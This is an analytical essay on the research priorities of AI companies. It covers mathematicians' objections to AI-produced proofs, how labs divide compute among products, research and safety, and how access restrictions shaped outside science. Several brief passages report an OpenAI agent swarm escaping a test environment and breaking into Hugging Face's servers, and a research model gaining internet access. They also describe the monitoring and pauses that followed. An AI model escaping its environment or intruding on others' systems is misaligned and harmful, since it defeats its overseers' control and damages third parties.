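The declarations and the letters around them combine at least four complaints: that companies choose the wrong problems, write up results badly, assign credit wrongly and undermine the training of students. The *Open Letter about the Mathathon* mixes several complaints within a few paragraphs. Its signatories object to an event that Caltech had planned for 30 October, at which participants would try to solve open problems by prompting AI models, with $2 million in credits from Anthropic and OpenAI. They accuse AI companies of using mathematics as advertising, communicating results poorly, harming the careers of people who are proving the same theorems, and leaving mathematicians to check everything without pay.

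Participants at such an event type the prompts themselves, and no company manager has to approve each problem. The critics objected anyway, so most of their concerns must be about something other than who sets the agenda. One can sort the complaints by asking which would still apply if mathematicians chose every problem that AI companies worked on.

| Complaint | Would it survive? | What would meet it |
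|---|---|---|
| Companies choose the wrong problems | No | Giving experts a say in the choice |
| Results are badly written up | Yes | More time and more people for each paper |
| Credit goes to the wrong people | Yes | Careful citation and disclosure of sources |
| Students lose their training | Mostly | New ways to train, and leaving some problems alone |

The complaint about writing is the best supported. Calegari's verdict on the October papers supports it, and Collas notes that one of OpenAI's August results, in group theory, relied on an unrefereed preprint with typographical errors and on an assumption that experts regard as strong. The August manuscripts also named no human authors, so readers had nobody to contact with questions. These problems would be just as serious if leading mathematicians had chosen the research topics.

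Mathematicians disagree about credit. The Leiden group holds that credit and responsibility belong to people and never to automated systems. Harris recounts in *mathematics is not rational really* that Gowers gave his disagreement with this passage as a reason for not endorsing the Declaration. In *Egoless Mathematics in the AI Era*, Karthik C. S., Sahai and Xue (2026) ask whether mathematicians have tied the worth of their work too closely to results and displays of individual ability. None of this excuses a company that fails to cite the people whose ideas its model used, but that failure is also unrelated to which problem the company chose.

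Supervisors often give students problems chosen to develop their skills, and the medallists worry that AI will break the chain by which one generation teaches the next. *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026), The Straits Times' report on the October release, cites experts who expect graduate students to suffer most. Part of the remedy would be for companies to leave some problems alone, which is a decision about what research to pursue. According to the letter about the Mathathon, mathematicians customarily take care not to overtake a colleague who has nearly finished. A company that tries thousands of problems at once could hardly follow this custom unless people told it what they were working on, and many would hesitate to do so after the Navier–Stokes affair.

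### Whether AI solved the problems experts cared about

The complaint that companies choose the wrong problems is weak for Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, since mathematicians had singled out both long before. Less famous problems test the complaint better, and one of the signatories inadvertently provided such a test. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won a Fields Medal in 2022, told Proofs and Prompts that the October release claimed proofs of every major open problem he had mentioned publicly in a talk, an article or a grant proposal. He had expected a few of them, but "not all at once."

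This is close to a ranking that an expert made in advance, without knowing what a company would attempt. He had put those problems forward throughout his career, and he had no reason to flatter OpenAI. But the list is one mathematician's, and the problems he discussed in public were the easiest for OpenAI to find. His distress is also evidence about the complaint itself, because he had wanted these problems solved and was upset by the speed and completeness of the release.

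In number theory, by contrast, Calegari writes that the October release made "barely a dent" in the general problems of functoriality and reciprocity. These problems, which experts rate very highly, are central to the Langlands program, a vast set of conjectures that link number theory to other parts of mathematics. OpenAI may not have given its model these problems, or the model may have failed to solve them. Only the first would be a fault in the company's choice of problems.

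The Association for Human Mathematics objected that mathematicians did not ask for the October work. Aaronson replied by imagining G. H. Hardy asking Srinivasa Ramanujan who had asked him to prove all those bizarre identities. Mathematicians do not usually seek permission to prove things, and the Leiden group itself counts "autonomously guided research" among the strengths of the field. It is hard to claim that freedom for professors and deny it to mathematicians at a company. The comparison with Ramanujan is weaker on volume, since he never sent Hardy 722 papers in a day. Aaronson still wants mathematicians to press the companies to behave better.

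The complaint has more force for questions that no one has put on a list. Since he was 15, Calegari has wanted to know what ζ(3) is, the sum of the reciprocals of the cubes (1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + 1/64 + ...). Roger Apéry proved that it cannot be written as a ratio of whole numbers. A company could easily have put that statement on a list of targets, and a computer could check a proof of it. Calegari thinks the statement captures little of the real problem, which is to explain where such numbers come from. Apéry's proof has inspired him for more than 30 years because it hints at a connection between algebra and arithmetic that nobody has yet worked out.

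## How AI companies divide staff and computing power among their own research

Dividing computing power among an AI company's own AI research projects is harder than adding one more theorem to a list of 4,000. A large experiment can tie up many chips for weeks, whereas the company hardly has to drop anything to fit in another theorem. Several of the managers who turn projects down are AI researchers themselves.

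### Why companies have to ration compute

Compute is nearly fixed in the short run because companies contract for it long before they use it. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes contracts worth $417 billion that start in 2026 or 2027 and last from one to 20 years. A company can sometimes add capacity within months, as Anthropic did through a series of SpaceX deals beginning in May 2026. But in any given week, a chip that serves customers cannot also train the next model, run an exploratory experiment or test a safety method.

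A sudden jump in customer demand can take computing power away from research. In March 2025 a new image feature brought ChatGPT a million new users in one hour. According to *The Era of Subsidized AI Model Usage is Over*, from the investor newsletter UncoverAlpha, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman admitted that the company had borrowed compute from its research division to cope. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later complained in a video that demand for products such as image generation was making it hard to invest in research, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*. He was also arguing for more data centres, so he had a reason to stress the shortage.

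A company that reserves computing power for research may lose customers. When Anthropic capped usage at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own usage limits, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Anthropic also schedules training around the busiest hours, so the same chips can serve customers and train models at different times of day.

Managers then divide whatever is left for research among projects. In Core Memory's podcast interview *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), Mark Chen describes ranking some 300 internal projects in a lab of about 500 people. In taekim's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman says these allocations cause the most intense conversations inside the company, since every team has people whose productivity depends directly on how much compute they get. Google and Meta must also divide their chips between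 their AI labs and the rest of the company's uses. Epoch AI's first guess is that each lab gets roughly half, with much of the rest going to uses such as cloud customers and recommendation systems.

Aghion and Tirole's theory predicts roughly this arrangement, since Chen and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, understand AI research very well. It also predicts that a researcher who expects to rank 290th out of 300 will put less effort into finding a good project.

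### What the published figures cover

The best figures come from Anthropic, which had to disclose its accounts before selling shares to the public. It spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as much as a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Most of this went to research and development, and less than a third is estimated to have gone to serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). The research share may have grown since 2025. Using press reports, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training that year and about $2.7 billion on serving customers, or 40 percent of the two combined.

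These numbers give a rough estimate of the sales Anthropic loses by using compute for research. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.286 billion. If a third of the compute, about $3 billion, served customers, each dollar of that compute brought in about $5.50, and more if the share was smaller. When customers are waiting, moving a dollar of compute from research to products could earn several dollars almost immediately. This estimate is too high if no customers are waiting, or if the next customer would pay less than the average one. Even so, Anthropic clearly does not allocate its compute to maximize this quarter's revenue.

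Anthropic expects its research to bring in revenue later. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the same filing, describes the company's core plan as having AI improve AI, and reports Anthropic's warning that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. So a large research budget is compatible with the critics' argument. That budget could also come under pressure, because Anthropic tells investors that it is working to raise its revenue per dollar of compute, which Forlini puts at a little over two dollars in the second quarter. The quickest way to raise that ratio is to cut research, because research adds to costs now and to revenue only later.

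"Research and development" is also a very broad category. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, tried to find out how much of it pays for the training runs that produce released models. Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, had disclosed their research compute when they went public. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the number of calculations each needed:

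cost = calculations ÷ (chip's peak speed per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × hourly price of a chip

Suppose a run needs 10²⁴ calculations on chips that have a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ calculations per second, achieve a quarter of that speed, and rent for $2 an hour. Dividing the number of calculations by the achieved speed gives the chip-seconds needed, and dividing by 3,600 converts these to about 1.1 million chip-hours, which cost about $2.2 million.

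By this method, final training runs took 22.6 percent of MiniMax's research compute spending and 12.3 percent of Z.ai's. An earlier estimate put OpenAI's 2024 share at 9.6 percent of about $5 billion. The rest went to experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, basic research and unreleased models. Denain and Wu caution that experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the calculations than of the spending.

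Some of the other 90 percent at OpenAI must have gone to small adjustments to the next product, and some to ideas unrelated to it. The estimates do not separate the two or show how much went to safety. The critics' premise that commercial rewards set the agenda is about this division, so the total is very weak evidence of whether they are right.

### The pledge of 20 percent for superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a safety team, called superalignment, to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. It was led by OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and by Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

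The promise was smaller than it sounds because, on a natural reading, it covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. If OpenAI had secured 100 units, used them all in the first year, and then tripled its compute every year, the team would be owed 20 units in all, or 5 a year. That would be 5 percent of the company's compute in the first year and less than 0.2 percent of its 2,700 units in the fourth. OpenAI did plan to roughly triple its spending on compute between 2025 and 2026, according to Epoch AI.

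The team apparently did not get even this much. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never allocated the promised compute, and that the team received far less through the ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. One of them said the pledge had never had clear metrics. Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that his team had been struggling for compute and that safety had become a lower priority than products. Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Sutskever also left that month, and OpenAI disbanded the team soon afterward, according to OODA Loop.

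This case is the most useful to the critics because it concerns a specific amount of compute and several people gave the same account of it. It also shows that a title may count for little. Sutskever was a co-founder and the chief scientist, about as much formal standing as a domain expert can have in a company, yet his team could not get the compute its employer had announced. But his standing had already suffered in November 2023, when he joined the board's failed attempt to remove Altman and lost his own board seat. His team might have done better in the quarterly budget if he had not fallen out with the chief executive.

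It is also unclear how OpenAI used the missing compute. If it went to ChatGPT's customers, commercial demand directly displaced safety research. If it went to other researchers' experiments on reasoning, one group of experts lost compute to another, though the second group's work was also easier to sell.

### Researchers who left over the choice of projects

In February 2026 the news report *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* linked several departures to a narrowing of the company's research. One person familiar with OpenAI's research ambitions said the company was treating language models as an engineering problem and making big gains by scaling up compute, algorithms and data. The same person said that original "blue-sky" research was difficult by comparison, and that it became "increasingly political" for anyone outside the central teams.

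Chen rejected this description. He said that long-term, foundational research still received most of the company's compute and investment, and that hundreds of projects that researchers had started themselves were exploring questions "beyond any single product".

Both accounts could be accurate. Chen's claim about compute fits the 2024 estimate that only about a tenth of research spending went to final training runs, if he counts most of the other experiments as foundational. A researcher who wants to try something other than language models might count hardly any of them as foundational. Managers can also keep tight control while hundreds of small projects run, by letting researchers choose freely among experiments that need little compute and making the decisions about those that need a lot.

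In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, including some in FAIR, its fundamental research group, but spared the new team building its next frontier models. Alexandr Wang, who ran the division, told staff that a smaller organisation would need fewer conversations to reach a decision and would give each person more responsibility. In November Yann LeCun, FAIR's founder and a co-winner of the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, announced that he would leave to start a company. Meta said it would work with the new firm.

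LeCun had argued for years that language models would never lead to human-level intelligence, and he wanted to build systems that learn how the physical world behaves. Wang had made his name by running a company that labels data for AI developers. To some extent, a manager overruled an eminent scientist. But many equally well-qualified researchers disagreed with LeCun about language models, and models descended from them have since solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. A panel of AI experts might have made the same choice as Meta's managers. The better objection to Meta's decision is that a company should not put everything into one approach, even the leading one. That objection is weaker when investors are willing to fund the alternative elsewhere, as they did for LeCun.

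People who leave a lab are an unrepresentative sample of its staff. Suppose that 50 of a lab's 500 researchers think it neglects their kind of work, and that 30 percent of them leave within a year, against 4 percent of everyone else. Then 15 of the 33 leavers, or 45 percent, hold an opinion that only 10 percent of the staff had. A reporter who talks mainly to leavers will get the impression of widespread discontent. Testimony from people who stay is no more representative, because many own shares and all of them depend on managers for their compute. Testimony from either group is therefore more useful for establishing particular facts, such as whether a budget arrived, than for judging the general mood.

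### What companies publish and leave out

Limits on publication affect who can build on a company's research, but not what the company studies. They also make the job less attractive to scientists who want recognition from their peers, which raises what Aghion and colleagues call the cost of being directed. In April 2025, Heikkilä and Morris of the Financial Times described tougher internal reviews at Google DeepMind, including a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategically important. Google DeepMind replied that its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

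Some independent evidence supports the reporters. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found signs of a general decline in published AI research between 2023 and 2024, with a particularly steep drop at Google DeepMind. They suggest that competition and the lab's shift from pure research to building Google's Gemini models may explain the drop.

Unwelcome findings may be harder to publish than valuable ones. Wired reported in December 2025 that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left as the company grew reluctant to publish work on AI's harm to jobs. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team was under pressure to act as an advocacy arm. OpenAI said that it had broadened the team's work, and one of its executives, Jason Kwon, told staff that a company responsible for putting AI into the world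 should also build solutions to the problems it studies. Whichever account is fairer, OpenAI has an obvious interest in what its economists conclude about jobs, and it has no similar interest in the answer to a geometry problem.

Strauss and colleagues tried to measure this kind of neglect. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. With the help of a language model, they classified 1,178 of these as about safety and reliability. When a paper had authors at several institutions, they split the credit by the number of authors at each. They then searched all the titles and abstracts for words associated with risks that arise once people are using AI, such as misinformation, medical use and persuasion.

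Only 4 percent of the companies' papers dealt with any of these risks. Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies concentrate on making and testing models, and severely neglect what happens after release. They found no paper at all on whether people become addicted to chatbots or form relationships with them. But the universities' figure was 6 percent, which is not much higher. Dividing the number of papers on each risk by each group's total output gives a clearer comparison:

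| Risk or setting | University papers per 1,000 | Company papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 10 | 6 |
| Accuracy (invented facts, coding errors) | 8 | 16 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 4 | 5 |
| Effects on behaviour | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 4 | 3 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

The gap between companies and universities comes almost entirely from medicine and misinformation. The other risks make up about 3.5 percent of company papers and 3.2 percent of university papers. Universities have medical schools, which might explain much of the difference in medicine. The difference in misinformation is harder to explain innocently, since companies hold the records of how people use their models.

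Companies wrote twice as many papers on accuracy per 1,000 as universities did, as one would expect if commercial rewards influence the agenda, because customers notice invented facts and faulty code and stop paying. This suggests that commerce steers research towards harms to customers and away from harms to other people.

The counts for single risks are too small to support much more than that. The companies have only eight papers on misinformation in total, so missing a few would change the ratio noticeably, and a keyword search will miss some. Strauss and colleagues also note that they probably undercount Meta's work. A company may study a harm carefully and not publish the results. Its research agenda would then be sounder than it looks from its published papers, though outsiders would be no better informed. The sample also ends in March 2025, before AI agents did most of the things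 that now worry people.

Strauss and colleagues blame the neglect of everyday harms on profit, but also on a philosophy influential among AI safety researchers. That philosophy gives most weight to unlikely but catastrophic outcomes, and so treats the model itself as the source of danger. If they are right, the neglect comes partly from experts' own convictions, and giving those experts more power would not correct it. The same philosophy may explain why safety made up a larger share of the companies' papers (16 percent) than of the universities' (12 percent).

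### Spending on safety at the expense of speed

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports that in August 2026 the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, while it secured its research systems and extended its monitoring. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until smaller runs had produced more evidence that the model would behave as intended. Altman explained that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were advancing faster than safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

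OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It disclosed the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published in November.

These pauses are evidence against the idea that managers always put commerce first. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and a delay gives rivals time to catch up. Anthropic did not join OpenAI in pausing. Four days before OpenAI announced the August pause, Anthropic had said that its most capable models would need no pause if it kept to the safeguards in a 186-page report.

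OpenAI also had commercial reasons for caution. In July it had revealed that a swarm of its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A second incident could have driven away customers and brought lawsuits. The delay may also have been short. On 28 August, ten days after announcing the first pause, OpenAI began training the internal model that later solved the Navier–Stokes problem, so any work still on hold did not keep it from frontier training for long. During a pause the chips can do other work, including safety tests, so the company mainly loses time.

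The lasting changes may matter more than the pauses. OpenAI now has automated monitors that raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Its safety, security and research teams then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they can't, they must stop the run immediately (Fortune, 2026). This gives technical staff a power the superalignment team never had, because they can use it without first winning an argument about the budget. But it only lets them stop work, so they can't use it to start neglected lines of research.

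Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports OpenAI's estimate that monitoring adds 20 percent to the compute needed to run the models it covers. The 2023 pledge happened to use the same percentage, but it was for research into unsolved problems rather than for monitoring models that OpenAI is already using.

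Companies fund a good deal of safety work that brings in no direct revenue, including research on how models reason and tests of whether they deceive people. Some of this work still helps sales. Dario Amodei told Fortune that Anthropic had found "synergies" between safety and what its business customers want, because businesses value trust and reliability. A purely commercial company would therefore fund some safety research, but it would have less reason to fund work on dangers that no customer has met yet, or that would fall mostly on people who are not its customers.

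According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation and must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. A trust with no financial stake in the company elects most of its board. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down in the filing its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. How the filing describes safety is weak evidence of what the company actually spends on it, because a company addressing investors has a strong incentive to sound careful with their money. The share of compute that goes to safety would be much better evidence, but the figures from the filing that Downing and EconoTimes describe do not include it.

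### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026) sets out both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust, said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and gave no further details.

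Korbak said he was told he was fired over how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

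Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. Both sides have strong reasons to present the facts in their own favour, and OpenAI may also have legal reasons for saying little. The researchers may have broken a rule that managers then enforced more strictly because the disclosures were embarrassing.

The case has little bearing on how OpenAI divides its research effort, because the dispute is about who may share what information with outsiders. In the accounts that Chan reports, nobody claims that managers denied the three dismissed employees computing power, cancelled their projects or told them what to study. Three dismissals are also too few to show a trend in staffing, and OpenAI has since agreed to let METR and other assessors work inside the company.

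The researchers' fear that the firings have discouraged open disagreement is more relevant. Managers who rank 300 projects depend on researchers to tell them when a favoured project is dangerous or a neglected one is urgent. If researchers think candour is risky, even well-meaning managers will choose worse. It should become clear over time whether this has happened, for example from how many safety researchers leave and whether they give the same reason. The best evidence of OpenAI's priorities would be what became of Balesni's project, and whether anyone received the staff and time to continue it.

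## How access to models and research tools shapes the work of outside scientists

A company can influence what outside scientists work on by setting the price, terms and release date of a tool their research depends on. Economists studied this influence in the cases of laboratory mice and human genes long before AI models could do research, and their results are still the best evidence on what happens when one owner controls access.

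### How owners of AI models affect outsiders' choices

Price is now a small obstacle to ordinary use. Within two weeks of OpenAI's July 2026 offer of free access, researchers had sent in more than 13,000 applications for up to 65,000 places, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026). The company decided to fill the first 10,000 places by lottery. In November it doubled its target to 200,000 people and announced 50,000 new grants, first come, first served, each covering a researcher and up to two collaborators (OpenAI, *Broadening access to AI for scientists*). Neither method favours one topic over another among eligible applicants, so OpenAI has passed up a chance to steer research, which most funders would have taken.

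Limited computing power is a bigger obstacle. The new grants are for ChatGPT Plus, a subscription that has long cost $20 a month. OpenAI's median researcher uses $600 worth of models a day, which over 21 working days comes to about 630 times the subscription price. This exaggerates the gap, because subscribers can use more than $20 worth of computing at developer prices. But even if the figure is ten times too high, the insider still has about 60 times as much. The gap is wider for anyone who wants to train a model. Even 200,000 Plus subscriptions would cost only $48 million a year, about half a percent of what Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026.

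Outside scientists can test an idea with a good model, but they cannot try 4,000 problems at once. This probably pushes them towards questions that need more judgement than computing, which many mathematicians would say are the better questions.

Companies also choose who gets early access to a model. OpenAI gives Gowers access a few days before release, which is hardly enough time for him to get ahead of his colleagues, but it also lets him use its Pro models free after release. People who want to keep such privileges may hesitate to criticise the company that grants them.

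Some of the companies' influence on outside research would remain even if everybody had the same access. Gowers's group in Cambridge has been trying to get computers to prove interesting theorems by working out how people do it. He says one of the main motivations for this work "has disappeared" because language models can now prove such theorems without that understanding, though he still finds the question of how people do it interesting.

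Outside scientists cannot use a company's unreleased models, even if they can pay. On 30 September 2026 theHigherGeometer posted a passage from a set of recommendations that asks AI companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models the wider scientific community cannot use. Six days later OpenAI published its 722 manuscripts. If companies complied, their models would probably solve many of the same problems soon after release, but thousands of people would choose the problems and could all start on the same day. The companies would know less about a model's abilities when they decided whether to release it.

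Scientists also worry that a company will learn of their idea and complete the work first. Research POP's *Could your chatbot reveal a research direction to a scientific rival?* (2026), a summary of a report in Science, describes how people now discuss unpublished results with chatbots without knowing exactly what happens to the text. Buckmaster's allegation against OpenAI, which the company denies, gave this worry a concrete example. OpenAI says that by default it does not train models on data from its academic programme, but scientists have to take this on trust, so they may change their behaviour even if every company is honest.

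How much a mathematician changes the way she works for fear of leaks should depend on how useful the model is. Suppose she has a 40 percent chance of completing a proof alone and a 60 percent chance with a model, and that she would lose the result if it leaked. She should use the model as long as she puts the chance of a leak below one in three, because 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4. If the model would raise her chance only to 44 percent, she should use it only if she puts the chance of a leak below one in eleven. Fear of leaks will probably stop people from chatting casually about half-formed ideas well before it stops them from using a tool that does much of their research.

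### What happened when DuPont's mice became freely available

In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two kinds of genetically engineered mice. Oncomice are prone to cancer, and Cre-lox mice let scientists switch off a gene in a chosen tissue. DuPont imposed strict licence terms on academics, including "reach-through" claims on whatever later research produced. In the late 1990s the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) reached two agreements with DuPont that removed those claims and gave academics a free licence. The mice became available through the Jackson Laboratory, a large non-profit supplier.

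Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2008), in *Of Mice and Academics*, treated these agreements as a natural experiment because mouse geneticists had not expected them. Each engineered mouse has a founding paper, so later citations to that paper give a rough record of how people used the mouse. The agreements affected about a tenth of the more than 2,000 founding papers in the sample. Murray and colleagues compared the change in citations to those papers with the change for the rest. Suppose papers on the freed mice went from 10 citations a year to 12, while papers on other mice fell from 10 to 9 as they aged. The estimated effect would be 3 citations a year: the 2 gained plus the 1 that the papers on freed mice would otherwise have lost.

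Citations to the affected papers rose by 20 to 40 percent relative to the others, according to a later summary by Heidi Williams. Most of the increase came from researchers or institutions that had not cited the mouse before. The citing papers also appeared in a wider range of journals and had many more keywords not previously linked to that mouse. More papers will bring some new keywords anyway, and a paper can cite a mouse without using it. But if the same laboratories had just done more of the same work, the increase would not have come mainly from newcomers.

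The two agreements also had different effects. Cre-lox mice had been hard to get at all, and opening access to them mainly increased citations in basic research journals. Scientists could already get oncomice, but had needed further licences as their work came closer to a product. After the oncomouse agreement, citations rose in applied journals as well as basic ones. The kind of research that DuPont's restrictions had held back apparently depended on the stage of research at which they applied.

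These results support part of the stage model in which universities let scientists choose their own approach. That freedom is supposed to start new lines of research, but it achieves little if scientists cannot get the tools they need. In the published version of the study, Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues (2016) added that greater openness did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice. This only partly answers the usual defence of restrictions. The mice's creators published papers about them and had academic reasons to continue, while a company that spends billions on an AI model might well spend less if it had to share the model immediately.

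### Celera's genes

The biotechnology company Celera gave economists an even better test, because it controlled access to the sequences of some human genes for a short time and never controlled most of the others. The public Human Genome Project began in 1990 and posted its sequences online within 24 hours. Celera started sequencing in 1999, published a draft genome in 2001 and then stopped. Anyone who wanted its data on a gene had to accept its terms until the public project sequenced that gene too. The public project had sequenced all of Celera's genes by 2003.

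Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, describes Celera's terms for access to its data. Academics could use the data free for non-commercial research if they agreed not to redistribute it. Universities that bought access to the database paid $7,500 to $15,000 a year for each laboratory, and drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million. Anyone who wanted to develop a product had to negotiate a licence. Customers knew the data would soon be free but paid because, according to Celera's head, Craig Venter, they "didn't want to wait for it."

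Of the 27,882 genes in the study, Celera held 1,682 for a time. By 2009 these genes averaged 1.2 publications each, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year, and about 3 percent had led to a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4 percent of the others. This was partly because the public project had first targeted genes of known medical value, such as the one linked to Huntington's disease, which left Celera with less promising ones.

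Williams therefore also followed the same genes over time and found that publications on them jumped in the first year after they became public. She then compared Celera genes that became public in 2002 with those released in 2003. Earlier research on a gene did not predict which group it fell into, so the extra year of restriction was close to random. The two groups soon drew similar numbers of papers each year, but in 2009 scientists still knew less about the genes released in 2003. This pattern fits a permanent loss of one year's research from the extra year of restriction. Overall, Williams estimates that Celera's terms reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 percent.

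Academics could use the data free, so price cannot be the whole reason. Williams points to the difficulty of agreeing on licences. A drug company that develops a test before signing has already spent its money, which weakens its bargaining position. If it tries to sign first, Celera does not know what the test will cost to develop and may ask for too much. So scientists whose work might one day lead to a product could reasonably decide to study a different gene.

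Williams does not conclude that Celera did harm overall. The public project moved its completion date from 2005 to 2003 after Celera appeared, and many observers credit Celera with the change. Celera held only 6 percent of the genes, so if all genes had attracted equal interest, a 25 percent loss of research on those genes would have reduced total gene research by about 1.5 percent. Getting the other 94 percent even a few months earlier could have made up for that. AI companies can make the same defence, because their models might not exist if investors had not expected the companies to control them.

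### Why gene patents had little effect

Patents on genes seem to have mattered much less. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, compared genes in successful US patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones. They also used differences in leniency among patent examiners, which make a grant partly a matter of luck. Neither method showed an important average effect on later research or products.

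The most likely explanation is that a patent does not restrict access to information about the gene. An applicant has to describe the gene in a public document, so anyone can read about it whether or not the patent office grants the patent. The owner must find out who is using the gene and decide whether to sue, and few owners want to sue a university laboratory. Celera's customers, by contrast, had to agree to its terms before they saw the data. Neither study tests this explanation directly, and the two cover different genes and kinds of owner.

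If this explanation is right, ownership matters less than whether the owner can keep people out at the start. A company that runs a model on its own servers can exclude people more completely than Celera could. Without going to court, it can refuse a user, limit how much work she does with the model, or block certain kinds of questions.

### AlphaFold 3 and the tools that followed

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including possible drugs. Nature published the paper describing it in May 2024 without the code or the weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run. Scientists could use the model only through a website. Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open* quotes a Nature report that the company thought this was the right balance between research access and its commercial interests. Isomorphic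 Labs, DeepMind's sister company, was applying AlphaFold 3 to drug discovery.

Scientists objected that they could not reproduce the AlphaFold3 work. Nature's editor-in-chief appeared to suggest that DeepMind had withheld the code for biosecurity reasons, but DeepMind never explicitly said so, according to *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, an opinion article from ASBMB, a society of American biochemists. DeepMind quickly gave way. That November it released the code for non-commercial use and made the weights available to academics on request.

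By then outsiders were building their own versions. MIT News' *Researchers introduce Boltz-1, open-source model predicting biomolecular structures* reports that the restrictions set off a global race to build a version that companies could use too. The dates given below for the Boltz models come from *Open source protein models*, a comparison of the main competitors.

| Model | Released | Who may use it |
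|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | May 2024 | Anyone through the website; academics may apply for the weights |
| Boltz-1 | November 2024 | Anyone |
| Boltz-2 | June 2025 | Anyone |
| OpenFold3 | October 2025 | Anyone, including drug companies |
| IsoDDE | February 2026 | Isomorphic Labs and its partners |
| ESMFold2 | May 2026 | Anyone |

According to Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*, a consortium led by Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University "painstakingly dissected" AlphaFold 3 to make OpenFold3. Drug Discovery Online reported in November 2025 that OpenFold3 came close to matching the original. Because access was restricted, skilled scientists had spent much of 17 months rebuilding something that already existed, and citation counts would not reflect that lost time. The competition also had benefits, such as Boltz-2's ability to predict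 how strongly a drug binds to a protein, which AlphaFold 3 could not do.

Isomorphic Labs then kept its next model, IsoDDE, private. AlQuraishi called it a major advance but said that "we know nothing of the details", according to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*. The company has drug-development deals with Johnson & Johnson, Eli Lilly and Novartis. Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced in November that it had raised $5 billion, partly to scale up IsoDDE.

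Scientists were able to embarrass DeepMind because it had published in a journal that normally expects authors to share their code. Isomorphic avoided that problem by releasing its own 27-page technical report.

DeepMind has dissolved the AlphaFold team, though its public database and website remain available. John Moult, who co-founded the contest that AlphaFold dominated in 2020, was not surprised. He told Randolph, in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, that the company had picked protein structure because it could show cleanly whether it had succeeded. Biologists still struggle to predict how proteins switch between shapes as they work. DeepMind's preference for problems with checkable results affected both what it started and when it stopped. Outside scientists could carry on without the company because they had rebuilt so much of AlphaFold themselves.

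### Whether the results apply to rented AI models

An unreleased AI model is most like the Cre-lox mice before the agreements, because few outsiders can get it. The mouse study suggests that releasing such a model would bring in new people who ask different questions. Williams's result suggests that the loss from a delay is lasting but limited, so if a developer holds a model back for three months, the field might lose about three months of the work outsiders would have done with it.

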